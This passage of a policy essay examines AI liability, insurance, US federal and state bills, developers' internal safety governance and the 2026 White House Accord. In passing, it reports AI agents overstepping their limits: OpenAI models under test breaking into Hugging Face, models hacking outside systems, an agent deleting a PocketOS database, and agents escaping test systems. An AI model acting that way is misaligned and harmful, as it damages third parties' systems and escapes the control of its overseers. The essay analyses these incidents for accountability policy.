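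A few insurers now sell AI-specific policies that cover problems such as false output, leaked data and copyright claims. Their limits reach $50 million, one-fortieth of the minimum Trout proposed for frontier developers. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

Insurers' greatest difficulty is that many customers could claim at once. Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of companies. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude failures of the underlying model for now. A deployer with such a policy would have no cover for the part of the risk it controls least, which strengthens the case for making the developer liable. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model failed or the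 deployer set it up badly.

Past claims are also of little help in setting prices. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so claims data may be out of date by the time insurers have analysed it. Trout and colleagues suggest testing agents directly, much as cyber insurers test a customer's defences. They think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. Several of the paper's authors work for insurers, and others for OpenAI and Anthropic, so many have a stake in this market.

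*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the usual criteria for an insurable risk to AI. One of these is that the maximum loss is bounded. The loss from a deleted database meets this criterion more easily than the loss from a trillion-dollar disaster. Punitive damages make the maximum loss even harder to predict. Trout and colleagues note that barring them would make AI liability more insurable, whereas Weil wants to expand them.

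A law that required $2 billion of cover immediately could therefore halt frontier development, unless developers had already formed a mutual or the state supplied the cover. A $50 million requirement would be easier to meet but would hardly affect a company worth hundreds of billions. Harvard College (2026) describes a version of Weil's framework in which the required cover rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil also wants the requirement to apply before public release, since OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face.

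### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of nuclear comparisons point out that AI lacks the central control, physical limits and distinct disasters of nuclear weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that civilian nuclear power is a better comparison. This only partly answers the objection, because reactors also differ from AI models in ways that matter for liability.

The small number of frontier developers makes it easier for an insurer to study each one closely, but leaves fewer companies to share a loss. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that American reactor owners can raise. The developers are also direct rivals, whereas most American electricity companies served separate areas when they set up their inspection body in 1979.

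A reactor accident happens at a known site with a known operator, but the developer behind an AI incident can be hard to identify. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events without learning whose model had broken in, and Weil notes that OpenAI provided the answer. If harm arises from many companies' agents reacting to one another, there may be no single developer to hold liable.

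The lack of information about losses is a weaker objection, since insurers had little experience of reactor accidents in 1957 either. Trout reviewed how insurers had priced nuclear, cyber, pandemic and terrorism risks, and found that they did fairly well with dangers they had recognised but could not measure precisely. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. Naming specific AI catastrophes in the law would help insurers with recognised dangers, but not with those nobody has considered.

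The comparison is weakest on who should pay, because nuclear law channels liability to the operator, whereas Trout would channel it to the model's designer. He argues that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially as models act more independently and customers understand them less. The comparison works reasonably well when a developer runs a model on its own servers, since the developer is then partly the operator too, and it works best when the developer is testing its own model. It works badly for models that anyone can download, because users can copy them, remove their safeguards and pass them on, which a reactor's owner cannot do with a reactor.

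Japan's government could finance payments to the people who fled Fukushima, but some experts fear that AI could cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Charges imposed beforehand might still discourage conduct that could lead to extinction. Trout also expects precautions against insurable disasters to reduce the existential risk, to the extent that the two share causes.

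### Bills in Congress and the states

Legislators have borrowed parts of these ideas, but the main federal bills rely more on existing product and computer-crime law.

| Bill | Who would be liable | Standard | Who could sue | Latest step reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers under separate rules | Product liability, including defective design and failure to warn | US and state attorneys general and private parties, against developers | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
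| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers: lacking reasonable safeguards when they had reason to know it could hack | US and state attorneys general, for court orders | Announced in October 2026 |
| Rhode Island and New York bills | A user or intermediary at fault, otherwise the developer | Strict for the developer, if the act would be a legal wrong by a human | The injured party, as in other injury claims | Introduced by July 2026 |

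Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Hawley's office presents it largely as a way to protect children from chatbots. The bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the question OpenAI is disputing in the Florida State University cases. Under part of the bill, liability still depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, so it is less strict than Weil's rule. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. A foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits.

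The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, comes closer to responding to the test breaches. MeriTalk reports that it would make developers criminally as well as civilly liable, and Murphy said that the heads of large AI companies could face prison. The bill would narrow the gap in computer-crime law for break-ins that nobody intended. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the operator and the developer, so the argument would probably be about whether it was reckless or its safeguards were unreasonable.

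The Rhode Island and New York bills come closest to Weil's position. They would give victims much of what vicarious liability gives them when an employee does wrong. But if exposing the access key at PocketOS was negligent, the developer might not be strictly liable for the deletion.

On 18 March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a 291-page draft bill covering AI safety, liability and political bias (Faegre Drinker, 2026). She had not formally introduced it when the law firm Manatt wrote *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Manatt thought the bill unlikely to advance as drafted, but expected its liability provisions to reappear in narrower bills.

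Any federal bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and a business leaders' group has already asked for AI liability rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state AI laws weaker than its own rules. A broader override could cancel stricter state liability rules before courts have used them.

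### Proposals to protect developers

Other politicians want to reduce developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which would shield developers from many civil suits if they made certain disclosures. It covers AI used in medicine, law and finance, according to NBC News Clone, a site that adapts NBC's reports. The argument for such a shield is that a doctor knows the patient and can reject the AI's advice, while the developer cannot check each use. Disclosure helps the doctor decide when to reject the advice, but it won't reveal a weakness that the developer has not found, and a developer with immunity has less reason to look for one.

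Trout and colleagues criticise the related idea of giving blanket immunity to companies that pass a certification. They fear it would replace liability insurance with a cruder test. A certificate also records how a system performed on one day, but models and their uses change every few months.

The White House's March 2026 proposals would have Congress override state AI laws to avoid a patchwork of rules that hinders innovation, according to Faegre Drinker. Developers that operate nationwide face higher costs if fifty states set different standards. That supports having a single national liability rule, but it does not show that the rule should be lenient.

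### Innovation and open models

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. A serious economic argument supports this worry. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 100, of which its developer earns 30 and customers keep the rest. Suppose it would also cause expected harm of 40. Society would gain 60, but a strictly liable developer would lose 10, so it would cancel the model.

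This is one reason Trout wants to cap liability and keep premiums affordable. The government could instead subsidise useful models directly, which would preserve the developer's reason to prevent harm. But officials would have to judge which models are useful, and developers would lobby them. Trout's narrow insurance requirement avoids part of the problem by exempting small companies.

Other critics accept developer liability but want it to play a smaller part. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until regulators are ready. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Regulation is still better suited to disasters that give no warning, and Trout does not regard insurance as a full substitute for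 regulation.

Open models are harder to fit into any of these designs. If developers had to pay for all the harm that strangers caused with models they had given away, companies with substantial assets would probably stop releasing them, while groups with too little money to pay damages could continue. The Rhode Island and New York bills avoid this by exempting the original developer from strict liability when a user or intermediary intended the harm or was negligent. Victims could still go uncompensated if that user or intermediary had no money.

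A compromise would hold the developer liable for dangers it could have found by testing before release, including how easily others could remove the safeguards. This compromise would bring back disputes over whether the developer took reasonable care, which strict liability was meant to avoid, but only for models the developer can no longer control.

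## Named responsibility inside AI companies

A developer that expects to pay for accidents still needs someone who can delay a release or stop a training run. The main American developers have published safety policies that assign parts of this job. The policies differ in whether they identify a decision-maker and who can overrule that person.

### Who decides at each developer

Versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before 2026 committed the company to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approved training and release decisions with the chief executive, oversaw the resources for carrying out the policy, and received staff reports of violations. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024.

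Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version gives vetoes over big capability advances to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what rival models already pose.

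The trust's approval matters because the new version also weakened an older promise. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. A company that reasons this way is like the five rivals whose precautions cost each of them more than they saved. Requiring the trust's consent at least gives a say to people who don't profit from the release.

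In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). However, thezvi points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The company has also judged its own compliance. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and fallen short in a few other ways, and it concluded that the risk was minimal.

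At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. Under the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board's safety and security committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own standards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time.

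Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its February 2025 framework listed three that might approve the response to a dangerous capability: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google compliance council. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of a model, which matters because a model can cause harm before its release. The framework doesn't identify one person who makes the final decision.

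Meta's February 2025 framework left approval to an unnamed "leadership team". xAI's August 2025 framework provided for risk owners, staff responsible for reducing particular risks, but did not name them.

| Developer | Who reviews the risk | Who makes the final decision | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal teams and, for some reports, outside reviewers | Chief executive and chief science officer | Board and trust, in certain cases |
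| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind | Safety councils | The relevant council | Not specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Unnamed leadership team | Not specified |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified |

Developers sometimes use their power to stop a release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That September, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns.

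But executives who have the power to act on a warning may still ignore it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company had noticed the danger. Like an airline's safety manager, a safety adviser at an AI company depends on an executive who is willing to act.

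### What the rules ask for

Governments have mostly asked developers to assign responsibility without specifying who should hold it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for managing severe risks. A company can keep that promise by making a committee responsible rather than a named person.

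The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more detailed. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and divides the work into four parts:

- Oversight belongs to the board or one of its committees.
- Ownership of the risks belongs to senior executives, who may pass parts of it to managers such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring belong to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or product development.
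- Assurance, which means checking that the rest works, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit.

Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Monitoring is kept separate from product development, which resembles the position of shipping's designated person ashore. Unlike the aviation rules, the code does not require one person to have final authority over both the budget and safety. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for these models.

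Article 26 of the Act itself also requires businesses that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement, which has not yet taken effect, is a sensible safeguard against making an untrained employee take the blame for a system's mistakes. But a recruiter who can reject individual recommendations has no say over how the developer trained the model.

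California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow them. The law does not require a named safety officer, but developers must give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. This will make it harder for executives to claim later that they did not know about a reported danger.

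New York came closer to requiring an officer. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, required a developer's safety protocol to designate "senior personnel" responsible for compliance, which could have meant several people. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) identifies safety audits as the distinctive feature of Illinois's law. An audit can reveal that nobody is responsible for a risk, but it doesn't assign that responsibility.

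The law firm also compares the state laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. The agreement the companies signed at the White House in September contains much the same ideas.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Their page of commitments describes four layers of control:

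1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and ensures that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the other groups and ensures that somebody fixes any problems.

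No named person is responsible for any of the layers. The second and fourth layers also share a duty. If an auditor finds that agents can escape from a test system, the internal team and the board committee must both ensure that the company fixes the flaw. The team may assume that the committee will insist on the repair, while the committee may assume that the team is already handling it. Neither necessarily has the authority to fund the repair or stop the tests.

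OpenAI's signature, for example, does not settle who at the company must answer for a breach of the Accord. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed, but under the company's 2025 framework the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate makes the final decision on a release.

The signatories argue that the Accord sets a common minimum for direct competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step" that every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that safety earns the trust that innovation depends on. Amodei was more cautious and called the Accord only "a start".

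This argument has some merit, because a voluntary agreement can take effect before Congress passes a law, and a company is easier to criticise for missing a target it has publicly accepted. The Accord also leaves room for its measures to become law later. If the main obstacle is that each developer is waiting for the others to hire an auditor, agreeing on a date could help. It will help less if a developer gains more from an early release than it loses from a bad audit.

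Critics concentrate on this lack of consequences. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* excerpts an article in which a former member of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States compares the Accord with the agreements that committee negotiated. Those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The Accord's main passage states what the companies "believe" each of them "should" do, wording that government lawyers would have struck out. The criticism of the wording is slightly overstated, because the closing passage describes the companies as "committed" to the controls. It still provides no penalty for abandoning them.

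The companies also decide what many of the commitments mean. Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI regulation, objected that the Accord defines neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls", according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said that it lets companies define safety on their own terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds the same gap in the audits, because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or ask an auditor to examine only the safest parts. Her objection is sound, as the operators' licensing examinations at Three Mile Island showed, although she runs a business that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements.

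When a reporter asked Trump who should be held accountable if an AI agent commits a crime, he instead talked about the government's new name for the technology, according to Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary "Self-Policing" Accord* (2026). He called the voluntary accord that tech CEOs signed "morally binding".

On 3 December, officials and the companies added deadlines to the agreement, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still describes the agreement as nonbinding.

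The dates show whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor can influence a release. A useful test would be to trace a serious finding from the auditor to the board and identify who decided how to respond. Companies might resist publishing such findings, especially if victims could use them in court.

Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' promise to meet regularly to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Developers may therefore hesitate to agree on a joint pause that would solve their incentive problem, even if agreeing on how to test a model is legally safe.

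### How AI roles compare with aviation

The nearest equivalent to an airline's accountable executive is usually the developer's chief executive, not its safety officer. The chief executive already controls the money and can stop a release. Checks on the chief executive from outside the company are mostly missing.

| Role or arrangement | Control of money | Power to stop work | Acceptance by a regulator | Personal consequences |
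|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation accountable executive | Yes, by law | Yes | European authorities examine the choice; American companies choose | Dismissal possible; no automatic penalty |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, before 2026 | Oversaw resources for the policy | Shared with the chief executive | No | Set by the company |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Yes, subject to the board | No | Dismissal by the board |
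| OpenAI's safety committee | No direct control | Can halt a release | State agreements protect its powers, but no regulator approves its members | None specified |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Not specified | Can withhold approval | No | None specified |
| Risk owners under the EU code | Company must provide resources | Depends on the company | No individual approval | None specified |
| White House Accord's board committee | Not specified | Not specified | No | None |

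Aviation's personal sanctions look weaker in the table than people might expect. A more important difference between aviation and AI is that an airline needs a certificate to fly and must identify an accountable executive as part of the system supporting that certificate. If the system fails badly, the regulator can ground the airline. American AI developers need no comparable licence to train a model, so the government has none to withdraw.

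At an AI company, control of money also has to extend beyond the safety team's budget, because testing competes with research for computing power and for time before a release. A safety officer with a budget of $100 million but no power to delay a launch by two weeks could buy many tests and still have no way to act on a worrying result. An officer with little money but a firm veto over launches could at least make the company choose between paying for more tests and delaying the launch.

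### Penalties for executives and staff

California's SB 1047 bill would have required an AI developer to designate senior staff to ensure that its safety protocol worked. It would also have given one executive, the chief technology officer or someone more senior, a personal duty to certify the company's compliance each year. Early versions made a false certification punishable as perjury, but legislators removed that penalty after the industry objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

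The AI Agent Accountability Act would go further than a false-statement rule by imposing criminal liability on developers. Prosecutors would still have to connect an executive to the conduct the bill prohibits, and a documented release decision would make that easier.

Britain already has a narrower law for online services. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company fails to comply, that manager may be guilty of a crime for not taking all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The manager is responsible only for the company's answer, not for every harm on the service, and can usually control whether the company complies.

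Penalties must be large to influence executives who own much of a valuable company. Suppose a chief executive owns shares worth $500 million and a safety delay would cut their value by 2%, or $10 million. If skipping the delay carries a 10% chance of a fine, the fine must exceed $100 million to outweigh the personal gain. A fine like the £81,620 one imposed on TSB's former technology chief would make almost no difference. A ban from running a frontier developer, imprisonment, or the loss of pay deferred for several years might matter more.

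Heavy penalties for mistakes by ordinary staff would probably do more harm than good. An engineer who misconfigures a test may be the first person to know that an agent has escaped, and regulators need that engineer to report it quickly. Denmark's aviation reporting law offers a better model because it punishes people for failing to report mistakes rather than for making them. Punishing someone who knowingly disables a safeguard without authority would still be reasonable. An executive who approved an unsafe schedule should not escape responsibility because an engineer was the last person to work on the system.

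### Senior managers and AI in British finance

British financial regulators apply existing personal duties to AI. In 2022 the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority asked whether they should create a separate senior management post for AI. Most firms that replied thought the existing posts were enough, and the regulators still rely on them.

If a bank uses AI to approve loans, the senior manager responsible for lending must take reasonable steps to control it and cannot ignore it as a separate subject. The chief operations officer is usually responsible for the technology, and the chief risk officer for the bank's risk controls. Large banks must also identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing the risks of their models. A failure in a loan system could involve all these managers, so the bank has to make clear who can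 switch the system off.

A named manager may not understand the AI system they are responsible for. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, 84% of firms using or planning to use AI had someone accountable for their approach to it. Yet 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because another company had built it. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance about AI systems senior managers need before relying on them.

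The TSB case suggests that accepting a supplier's word will not always be enough. A bank could test an AI system on past loan applications, limit the decisions it makes, and keep a manual process ready in case it fails. But the bank would need the developer's help to inspect how the system was trained. The bank's senior manager can be held responsible for using an opaque system where a mistake would be serious, but the regime does not cover the developer's executives merely because the bank uses their model.

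### When nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour

Some philosophers think named roles cannot solve the whole problem. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a responsibility gap, because their makers and operators cannot fully predict or control what the machines will do. He concluded that it would be unfair to hold anyone morally responsible for some of the results.

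This argument is stronger for a single action than for the decision to run the system. Suppose a developer runs an agent 5,000 times and each run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking out of the test. Nobody can know which run will break out, but if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breakout is over 99%. It is fair to ask an executive who knows the rate why the test system had a connection to the outside world.

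An executive without a reliable estimate must still decide whether to proceed. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An executive can be held responsible for accepting that uncertainty, even if no one can honestly promise what the model will do.

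An executive can therefore be held accountable without being to blame for a particular act. If the responsible corporate officer doctrine from American food law were applied to AI, prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive foresaw one exact action. However, the dissenters in *Dotterweich* objected to punishing people who knew of no wrongdoing, and their objection would apply here too. Civil penalties or removal from the post would be easier to justify than prison in those cases.

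The gap is harder to close when several companies' agents interact. For example, one agent might offer a price, another copy it, and a third sell heavily in response, causing a market crash that none would have caused alone. Each company's executive can answer for the limits on one agent, but nobody has authority over all three. An exchange that can halt trading could name a person to use that power. The open internet may have no equivalent, and making one developer's safety officer responsible for the combined behaviour would only leave another person to blame for harm they couldn't prevent.
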